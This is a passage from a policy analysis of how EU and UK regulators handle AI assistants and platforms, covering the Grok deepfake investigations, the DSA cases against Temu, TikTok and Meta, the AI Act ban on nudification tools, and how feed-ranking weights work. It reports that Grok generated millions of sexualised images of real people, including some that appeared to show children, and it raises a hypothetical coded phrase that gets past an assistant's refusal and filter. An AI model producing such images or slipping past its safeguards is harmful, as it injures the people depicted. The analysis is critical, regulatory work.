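AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, was one of two research groups that tried to measure the problem from outside. It collected about 50,000 requests that mentioned Grok and more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*.

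The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. From that sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The estimate for children is uncertain. It implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, each representing 230 in the total, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Researchers also had to judge ages from appearance, which adds further uncertainty.

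People often describe the figure in stronger terms than the Center did. Vergnolle writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category. The Center counted sexualised images, including realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the 23,000 may not have been illegal. But the count leaves out everything Grok made outside those 11 days and everything people made privately in the standalone app. Even the lowest plausible figure would be a terrible result for a feature a company had supposedly checked.

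### The European Commission's case

The Commission ordered X to preserve its data on Grok in January, then opened a formal investigation on the 26th. European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a case about how X put Grok into its service, rather than about any single image. The Commission suspects breaches of three articles of the DSA:

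- Article 34, if X failed to assess the risks properly, including before it launched functions with a critical impact
- Article 35, if its measures against those risks were inadequate
- Article 42, which governs what very large platforms must report

The risks in question are illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 case on X's recommender to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. This was sensible because, if Grok both makes pictures and helps rank posts, officials need to know whether the feed promotes Grok's own pictures. Separate studies of the image tool and the feed could easily miss that.

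X had left Grok out of its annual risk reports. Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", so it could cover Grok even if, as X's lawyers might argue, Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle examined how the companies and their technology fit together, found that Grok comes in three variants, and concluded that it is either part of X or a related system. This seems clearly right for the public replies, because the pictures were posts on X. It is less obvious for an app that people can use without visiting X.

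The Commission could have ordered X to act at once. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reported its warning that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". But by early December, more than ten months later, the case was still open and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings. The DSA sets no deadline. The Commission's case against the shopping site Temu took about 19 months from opening to fine, based on dates in PPC Land (2026). At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in August 2027.

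Some governments moved much faster. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). A block can protect people within days, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the assistant harmlessly, and it doesn't establish what X should have done.

### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not standalone Grok

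Ofcom, the UK's regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later into whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of these images spreading, and whether it removed them quickly. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it did not open the same investigation into xAI, which provides the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act gave it no power to do so.

The Act's rules on illegal content mostly cover what users share or find through search, so they applied to a picture that Grok posted in a thread on X. If someone made an identical picture privately in the standalone app, the rules generally didn't apply until that person uploaded it to another service, and then they applied to that service.

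Ofcom did have one possible case against xAI, because services that publish pornography must check users' ages. So it could investigate whether children could see sexual images in the standalone app, but not whether the app made those images from photos of real people without their consent.

Criminal law and data protection law don't depend on this boundary. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create such an image or ask for one, whichever tool a person uses. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is investigating X and xAI. Ofcom notes that this investigation covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, since a company must process someone's photo lawfully and fairly wherever the processing happens. Data protection law therefore applies to the model, the product and the service, but only where they use personal data.

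On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that officials had found a flaw in X's age checks that, under certain conditions, let accounts that had not proved their age open pornographic posts. X fixed the flaw after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped investigating X's compliance with its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding, but continued to investigate its compliance with the duties on illegal content.

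The flaw wasn't directly related to the Grok reports that started the case, so the October fix is weak evidence of whether X handled Grok properly. Narrowing the case may help Ofcom finish it sooner. But after nine months Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any fine. It planned another update before the end of the year.

### Closing the British gap

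The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers the power to extend the rules. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use that power. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), acknowledges that chatbots with similar risks can have different protections under current law.

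The proposals would require providers to assess and reduce the risk of their chatbots generating illegal material. Ofcom would gain the same powers over them that it already has over platforms, including the power to impose fines. This would shift the duty from services that spread illegal images towards products that create them. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

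This would close the gap that protected standalone Grok, but the new duties would cover only illegal content, not emotional dependence. The rules would also be hard to apply to a model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop, because no company provides a service that Ofcom could inspect.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which was not part of any service the Commission had designated. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the DSA's threshold. The Commission then had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT must meet the DSA's strictest duties by January 2027.

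By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, based on the six months to March 2026. That is more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) and less than half of Google Search (364 million). Search Engine Journal points out that the figure counts people who use ChatGPT's search, and many more use ChatGPT only to chat.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to people's prompts, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA) supports this description fairly well. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point to its definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do that, and people can make it their browser's default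 search engine. OpenAI had already been publishing transparency reports under the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024.

The designation also has practical benefits. Outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of its advertisements, which it began showing to European users in August. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same data rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Google had built AI Overviews into a search engine that the Commission designated in 2023, so nobody had to decide what kind of service it was.

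But "search engine" is an awkward name for an assistant that also writes essays, helps with homework and talks people through a divorce. The law firm Slaughter and May describes a long debate over whether an AI assistant could count as one. Google returns a list of other people's pages, while ChatGPT writes its own answer and may not retrieve any pages. ChatGPT also resembles a platform in some ways, because people can publish custom versions of it for others to use.

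It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT how to lose weight quickly. If it searches the web first, the answer clearly comes from the designated search engine, but if it relies on what the model learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the answer comes from a different function. The teenager sees the same chat window in both cases and may not notice whether a search took place.

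Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system of the search engine, and Vergnolle makes the same argument about Grok and X. They argue that even if it does not count, officials can examine how the model chooses, ranks and cites its sources. I expect OpenAI's first risk assessment to be the main test, because OpenAI will have to decide whether to include conversations in which people confide in ChatGPT and never search for anything.

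Under the Commission's reasoning, the rules also depend heavily on where a company puts its assistant. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A companion app with 60 million European users that didn't search the web or let users share anything might fit neither category. The EU could then have much the same gap as the UK, at least under the DSA.

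### WhatsApp and the line between public and private

The Commission can designate a service for only one of its features, as it did with WhatsApp. On 26 January 2026, the day it opened the Grok case, it designated WhatsApp as a very large platform because the app's Channels feature had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land. Channels lets people and organisations broadcast to anyone who follows them. Ordinary WhatsApp messages go to a chosen person or group, so they don't reach the public as the DSA requires of a platform. The Commission likewise designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messages.

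There is a good reason for this line. Few people would want a company to assess, and perhaps monitor, their private messages in order to reduce risks to society. But an assistant complicates it, because a conversation with Meta AI in WhatsApp is private and yet the company supplies half of it. The three services leave different parts of their AI uncertain:

| Service | Why the Commission designated it | AI use that the duties most clearly cover | AI use that is harder to place |
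|---|---|---|---|
| X | People publish posts to everyone | Grok's replies and pictures in public threads | The standalone Grok app |
| ChatGPT | It searches the web | Answers that use a web search | Answers from the model alone |
| WhatsApp | People broadcast through Channels | AI-made posts in Channels | Private chats with Meta AI |

The user count that triggers the duties can therefore be almost unrelated to the number of people who face the risk. For example, WhatsApp would lose its designation if Channels fell below 45 million European users for a year, even if 100 million Europeans talked to WhatsApp's assistant every day.

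### The EU's ban on sexual deepfake generators

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to the product itself, whether it is in a social network, a search engine or an app with 500 users.

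A ban on every system capable of making such images would cover most good image generators, so lawmakers added conditions, which *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces. A provider breaks the rule if making this material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make the material.

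Suppose our network's assistant can edit photos. The network trains it to refuse sexual requests and adds a filter that checks each finished picture, but a user finds a coded phrase that gets past both. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, account for foreseeable tricks, and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely. One successful trick therefore wouldn't necessarily put the network in breach. But the network must also correct misuse it knows about, so its defence would be much weaker if hundreds of people reported the phrase and it did nothing for a month.

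The ban is more demanding than the DSA in one way, because it makes inadequate safeguards illegal in themselves, whereas under the DSA the network chooses reasonable measures after assessing its own risks. The ban covers both standalone Grok and Grok on X.

However, the ban would not have covered much of what people complained about in January. The recitals exclude realistic, partially nude pictures if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would usually fall outside the ban, yet underwear and bikinis were a large part of what AI Forensics counted. Lawmakers had reasons for a narrow rule, since clothes shops offer AI tools that show customers in swimwear. But a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake bikini picture of her would usually have to rely on the DSA or national law instead.

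The AI Office enforces the ban for AI in very large platforms, and national authorities handle many other systems. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* adds that people can complain to the authorities or go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding these apps. The two laws work well together here because the AI Act covers the tool and the DSA covers the services that lead people to it.

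### New law or better enforcement

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. X already had a duty to assess Grok and reduce its risks, and the worst images were plainly illegal. Vergnolle asks how the Commission will deal with disputed harms such as disinformation if it can't enforce the DSA in a case like this. A new ban could let officials look active while the older case drags on, at a time when the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less.

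Governments and the European Parliament added the ban during negotiations in 2026, after the Commission had left it out of its November 2025 proposal (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi calls the ban rushed and points out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. EDRi also objects that companies in the EU can still export systems that are illegal to use there.

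Before lawmakers agreed the final text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that developers of open-source AI could face penalties for other people's misuse, even if they had taken proper precautions. The safeguards test partly addresses this concern, because what counts as reasonable depends on the system and how the developer released it. The test will still be difficult to apply, because someone who downloads an open model can remove its protections, and regulators will have to decide when this takes a "significant" technical change.

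Vergnolle's argument is strong for X but weaker for other services. The DSA's strictest duties don't apply to a small website whose only function is to undress people in photos, and before December no EU-wide rule on AI banned such a site outright. Supporters of the ban can also point out that X can dispute whether the DSA covers Grok as part of its service, while the ban covers Grok as an AI system on the EU market, whether or not it is part of X.

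The ban's effect will depend on enforcement. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but many of the sites' owners are hard to identify, and a fine of 7% of turnover does little to deter owners who can't be found. The Commission may achieve more through app stores and search engines, which are easy to identify and have a lot to lose.

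### Decisions that would settle the question

The Commission's decision on Grok will matter most, particularly its reasoning about related systems. If the Commission finds against X only because Grok's pictures appeared as public posts, the decision will offer little guidance on assistants that talk to people privately. If it treats Grok as a related system wherever the two products share data, accounts or technology, officials could apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT's conversations and to Meta AI in WhatsApp. X could challenge either decision at the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would be final.

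The Commission should also say when a change to an assistant is critical enough to need its own assessment. X added image tools, new models and public replies to Grok at different times. A decision that covered only the first launch would let companies add the dangerous parts later without a new assessment.

The Commission will face a related decision in 2027, when OpenAI submits its first assessment. If the assessment covers only web search and the Commission accepts this, most of what people do with ChatGPT will stay outside the DSA's strictest duties. In the UK, ministers must choose which chatbots the new regulations cover, and Ofcom must decide whether X broke the existing ones.

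The draft guidelines on the EU's deepfake ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and the final version should make clearer which safeguards suffice. The AI Office could then bring a case over an image generator that is available both inside a platform and on its own. If the same safeguards failed in both places and the AI Office treated the failures as one breach, companies would have much less reason to argue about whether the generator is part of the platform.

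## Whether risk assessments, audits and fines change what platforms do

A company can accept that the DSA covers its assistant, write a reassuring report, pass its audit and still launch the product it had planned, unchanged. The first very large platforms have had to assess their risks since August 2023, long enough to compare their reports with what happened on their services.

Suppose our network's assistant can edit photos. If the regulatory system works, the network records before launch that students might use the tool to make fake nude photos of classmates. It then adds a filter and measures how well it works, for instance by having testers make 1,000 attempts, of which the filter blocks 995. When users later find a phrase that gets past the filter, staff notice and fix it within days. Some harm would still occur, since five attempts in 1,000 got through even in testing. But the network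 would have met a fair standard for judging real companies, which is whether they name the risk, measure their safeguard and change it when it fails.

### What companies wrote about their risks

X didn't meet the first standard for Grok, which it left out of all three of its annual reports. Vergnolle found that the reports were also weak on the risks they did cover. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but decided that its controls were managing the problem, and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". X also treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and deciding which children could use the site. That approach doesn't cover a child who has never used X but whose photo someone else uploads.

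Companies rate each risk twice, before and after their safeguards, so even a serious risk can reasonably end up with a low rating. But readers can't check the second rating. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the reports of several social media companies. On Meta's five-tier scale for Facebook in 2024, child sexual abuse material started at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and copyright and similar violations at tier 2. After safeguards, Meta rated all three at tier 2, in effect claiming that child sexual abuse material was no more of a risk than copyright violations. This could be true if Facebook catches nearly all of it, but a tier number doesn't show how much got through.

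Ratings are also hard to compare between companies. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. A regulator can't tell whether Snapchat is safer than TikTok for a 14-year-old by comparing their reports.

Watolla also objects to X's description of itself as one of many services that "bad actors" misuse, because it shifts responsibility from the company to its users. For example, users asked Grok for the sexual images, but X gave them the tool and published the results.

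### The regulators' yearly overview

National regulators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which has to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. The first overview came out in November 2025. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, found that it discussed AI mainly as a part of recommenders and content moderation. The Board noted that AI moderation can be a risk as well as a safeguard, since the same software that finds terrorist videos can also remove lawful posts for reasons the company doesn't fully understand. Scott also pointed out that regulators still depended on companies to tell them about potential problems.

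According to Watolla, the Board summarised what companies and campaigners had written without judging whether any safeguard worked. It also named no best practices, although the DSA requires it to. Watolla's criticism that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised seems to be a misreading, because the sentence in question says that the Board did not give an overview of those risks.

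The second overview, from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), appeared in July. It covers 25 services and treats generative AI inside platforms in more detail than the first. The Board warns that people can use generative AI to write realistic fake reviews in large numbers or to get guidance on grooming children, and raises concerns about chatbots' effects on minors' mental well-being. The Board also notes that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some very large services.

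But the Board again declined to call any safeguard a good practice, and told readers not to treat the overview as guidance on how to comply. Its caution is understandable, because a company under investigation could cite the Board's praise in its defence. Still, our network's staff could learn from the overview what to worry about, but not whether a filter or an age limit would protect a teenager better.

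### Temu's fine for a poor assessment

The case of the shopping site Temu is the best evidence that a company can't satisfy the DSA just by submitting a document. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission also found that Temu seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal goods and did not properly examine how its recommender and its paid influencers could spread them.

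To check Temu's claims, an independent organisation bought products from the site on the Commission's behalf. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The announcement gave no percentages and the tests covered only certain products, so they can't show how much of Temu's whole range is dangerous. But Temu could have bought and tested a few hundred of its own products before writing its assessment. A company that assessed its AI assistant from general knowledge about chatbots, without testing the assistant itself, would be open to the same objection.

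*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and argued that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Temu may well be right about its systems, since the decision came 20 months after the assessment. The fine was the largest under the DSA at the time, but it came to just over €2 for each of the about 93.7 million monthly users Temu had reported in the EU.

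The fine led to new promises. On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its measures reduce them. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. But three weeks later, two years after the case opened, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

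### TikTok's feed

The Commission has also issued several sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. Such findings set out the Commission's case, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before any decision.

In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' well-being. TikTok had safeguards, but officials thought its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took too much time and skill to set up, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

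The November findings concern the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, creating a "rabbit hole". TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments, so it did better than X with Grok. However, the Commission believes that TikTok's safeguards don't work. It says that techniques to vary the feed have too little effect, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026).

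Martin reports that officials testing the feed obtained internal documents and data, and asked mental-health professionals and system designers to help them study about 20,000 videos. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their case was about repetition. They also said they didn't need access to the exact algorithm. The number of videos alone isn't very informative, since someone who watches 200 short videos a day would see 20,000 in just over three months. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how closely the tests resembled real use, and officials are keeping their methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can challenge the evidence, but the public can't yet judge it.

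TikTok was also able to measure the effect of at least one safeguard. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal review. The review found that TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

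Comparing users who have a safeguard with users who don't is one of the best ways to find out whether it works. It also leaves the second group unprotected, which is hard to defend when the danger is this serious and the experiment is long. But once a company has the results, it has no good reason to give regulators a rating in their place. A risk report could state how many harmful videos each group saw.

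The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and less on how long they watch. TikTok doesn't have to change anything until there is a binding decision, but officials said the case has already directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

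### Meta's scam advertisements

If the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta are right, they count more heavily against self-assessment than the Grok case does, because Meta knew about the risk. In its 2024 reports, Meta added its own category for deceptive and misleading content, which Watolla notes as an exception among the companies. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission argues that the risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram.

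Many of these scams use AI. In a typical one, a fake video shows a celebrity who has supposedly made money from an investment, and the ad links to a fraudulent site that asks for payment details. The Commission found millions of scam advertisements, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. It thinks Meta failed to study such tactics properly, detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, or give users adequate ways to report them.

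Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and told the Associated Press that it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). These totals don't show what share of scam advertisements Meta removed. If it removed nine out of ten, about 18 million were left, compared with 159 million if it removed half. A good risk assessment would estimate that share and report whether it was improving from year to year.

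Meta also has a financial reason to move slowly. Scammers pay for advertisements, so stricter checks on advertisers would take staff time and reduce Meta's revenue somewhat. Naming a risk in a report may therefore not be enough to make a company reduce it, though the financial incentive doesn't prove that Meta tolerated scams for the money.

In another preliminary finding, the Commission has made a similar complaint about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta hadn't properly considered outside evidence about how many young children use its services.

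### What auditors and researchers can check

Auditors should catch many of these problems before the Commission has to. Under EU rules from October 2023, they may run experiments on algorithms as well as read documents. To test a recommender, an auditor could create 100 accounts, have half of them linger on dieting videos, and count how many such videos the recommender shows each account over the next week. Repeating the test every year would show whether the company's safeguards were improving.

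The Commission's cases give little sign that audits have done this job. Its Temu announcement lists the evidence behind the decision, including the company's reports and answers, the test purchases and customs data. For Meta, the Commission lists outside evidence, the company's answers and complaints that came through Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Neither list mentions an audit. The lists may be incomplete, and auditors could have prompted improvements that never became public. But if an auditor had warned for years that Meta's safeguards against scams were failing, the Commission would have had good reason to mention it.

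Outside researchers can also find problems, if companies let them. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains its three grounds:

- X sold its blue checkmark in a way that deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation.
- Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and not transparent enough.
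- It barred researchers from collecting public data independently and put obstacles in the way of those who applied for access.

Two of these three grounds concern what outsiders can see. Their importance became clear within weeks, when independent groups rather than X published the first estimates of how many sexual images Grok had made. Other companies may have similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) mentions preliminary findings in October 2025 against TikTok on researchers' access to public data, and Jahangir reports that the Commission is also investigating Temu over data access.

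X had 90 working days to submit a plan for its archive and for researchers' access. On 16 February 2026, X, related companies and Elon Musk challenged the decision in three cases at the EU's courts, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X attributed the decision to an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and procedural errors. This is the first court challenge to a DSA fine, so the judgment could affect how boldly the Commission acts in later cases. But none of the three grounds for the fine required the Commission to judge a risk assessment, so the cases won't settle how good an assessment has to be.

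### From launch to decision

Temu's case is the Commission's first fine over a risk assessment, and the TikTok case is its first direct challenge to a major feed's engagement-based ranking. Dates from the Commission, Jahangir, Martin, PPC Land and Slaughter and May show how long each has taken:

| | Temu's illegal products | TikTok's "rabbit holes" |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in the EU | April 2023 | 2018 |
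| An early warning | Consumer groups complain, May 2024 | Chase Nasca's death, February 2022 |
| Strictest DSA duties begin | September 2024 | August 2023 |
| Case opens | 31 October 2024 | 19 February 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2025 | 6 November 2026 |
| Decision | 28 May 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| Commission accepts a plan | 26 October 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

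TikTok had been subject to the DSA's strictest duties for more than three years before the Commission set out its case about rabbit holes. If a case about an AI assistant took that long, officials could be describing the faults of a model the company had already replaced, and the company could reply, as Temu did, that its systems had changed.

The TikTok Lite case closed in 105 days, but TikTok gave up the feature voluntarily, so the case is a poor guide to how long disputes like these take.

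### Why the system has worked slowly

Weak methods explain some of the problems with the risk assessments. X left out a major product, Temu relied on general information, and the companies' ratings are hard to compare. The Commission could fix much of this by requiring common measures, such as the share of test requests for illegal images that a system refuses. Better methods would help less with TikTok and Meta, which had already identified some of the risks in question. If the Commission is right, they still kept features or practices that brought in users and revenue. A company with that incentive will change them only if it expects a large enough penalty soon enough.

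A lack of data is a bigger obstacle for researchers than for the Commission. The Commission can demand internal documents, and it tested TikTok's feed without the exact algorithm. The Board hopes that later overviews will benefit from the DSA's rules on data access. Better access could bring earlier warnings, especially about harms that develop over months, but the Commission would still have to act on them.

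The procedure is slow, partly for good reasons. Companies have a right to see the evidence and reply, and a rushed decision could fail in court. But these reasons don't explain most of the delay in TikTok's case, because the 33 months from the opening of the case to the November findings came before TikTok could formally reply. Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. They shouldn't have to do that again, so the next case about a feed ought to be much quicker, and inexperience won't be a good explanation if it also takes three years.

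The effect of US political pressure is harder to assess. American officials have criticised the DSA as censorship, and Scott thinks the Board wrote its first overview partly as a rebuttal. The companies have adjusted their reports too. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* found that in 2025 Meta softened its language on enforcement, Google narrowed its references to misinformation, and LinkedIn dropped references to earlier commitments on health misinformation. TikTok disclosed more about hate speech and elections. These changes are a reason to distrust the wording of the reports, since the danger to users presumably didn't change as quickly as US politics.

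The pace of the cases, however, doesn't suggest that American companies get much gentler treatment. The Commission took about 31 months to reach its findings on Meta's scam advertisements, slightly less than it took for the November findings on Chinese-owned TikTok. It also fined X before it fined Temu. These two comparisons can't rule out political influence, which could affect the size of fines or stop officials from opening some cases. But commercial incentives and slow investigations explain more of what is publicly known.

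### Evidence that the system works

Enforcement cases are a biased sample, because regulators investigate services where they suspect a problem. If a platform tested its photo tool, found that it could undress people and quietly dropped it, nobody outside the company would hear about it. The duties in the Digital Services Act may have prevented many harms in this way. Critics of the Act should take that possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that the Act works.

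The DSA requires companies to publish the assessments they carry out before launching critical new functions, so they can show such successes publicly. A convincing assessment of an AI assistant might report that it gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice in 4% of test conversations, that the company delayed the launch, and that the rate fell to 0.2% after the company retrained the model. An auditor could repeat the test after launch, when users had found new ways around the safeguards. Similar published results from several companies would be good evidence that assessments change products.

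The Commission could repeat its tests in the cases already under way. It could buy the same kinds of chargers and toys from Temu a year after accepting the plan and publish the failure rates from both tests. If it orders TikTok to change its feed, it could measure again how quickly someone who watches a few sad videos gets a feed full of them. If Meta introduces stricter checks on advertisers, an independent sample could show whether people see fewer scams, which would be much more useful than another count of the advertisements Meta removed.

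## Whose values a feed or assistant should serve, and whether they can be built in

The Commission's demand that TikTok give more weight to users' explicit requests makes sense if those requests are a better guide to what people value than their behaviour is, and if engineers can build a feed around them. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on X, and found each partly right.

### How a formula puts values into a feed

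A company can't simply tell its software to show people what they value, because nobody has measured how much each user would value each post. It wants to keep people entertained, but as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, that goal is too general to decide which post one person should see next. So the company falls back on engagement signals, and the recommender adds up its predictions of them:

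score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Suppose our network must rank two posts for one user. Post A insults a politician she dislikes, and post B explains how to claim a new housing benefit. The network has asked a sample of users whether posts were worth their time and trained a model to predict how she would answer.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.05 | 0.08 |
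| Probability of a reply | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of answering "worth my time" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score with weights of 1 for a like and 13 for a reply | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| Score after adding a weight of 3 for the survey answer | 1.95 | 2.14 |

Without the survey, post A scores four times as high as post B, although the user is three times as likely to say that post B was worth her time. If the survey answer has weight w, post B moves ahead once 0.34 + 0.6w exceeds 1.35 + 0.2w, or when w is above about 2.5. Engineers could also put post B first by reducing the reply weight, but they would have to cut it from 13 to below 0.375.

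The versions all use the same predictions and differ only in the weights. Someone at the company chooses those weights, and in doing so judges what deserves the user's attention.

Real rankers work in much the same way. X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that in August 2026 X published a new release of the code behind its feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through X's code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The software then adjusts the total, for instance multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

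These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, so the formula never counts how many people have reported a post. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also correct for how rare an action is. If people like 5% of the posts they see and reply to 0.5%, a reply weight ten times as large makes the two actions count equally on average. A larger weight on replies therefore doesn't prove that X cares more about replies than likes, though X did choose to make the rarer action count that much.

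### Whether people value what they engage with

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's feed with its users' stated preferences. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

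Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want in general, but a poor one in politics.

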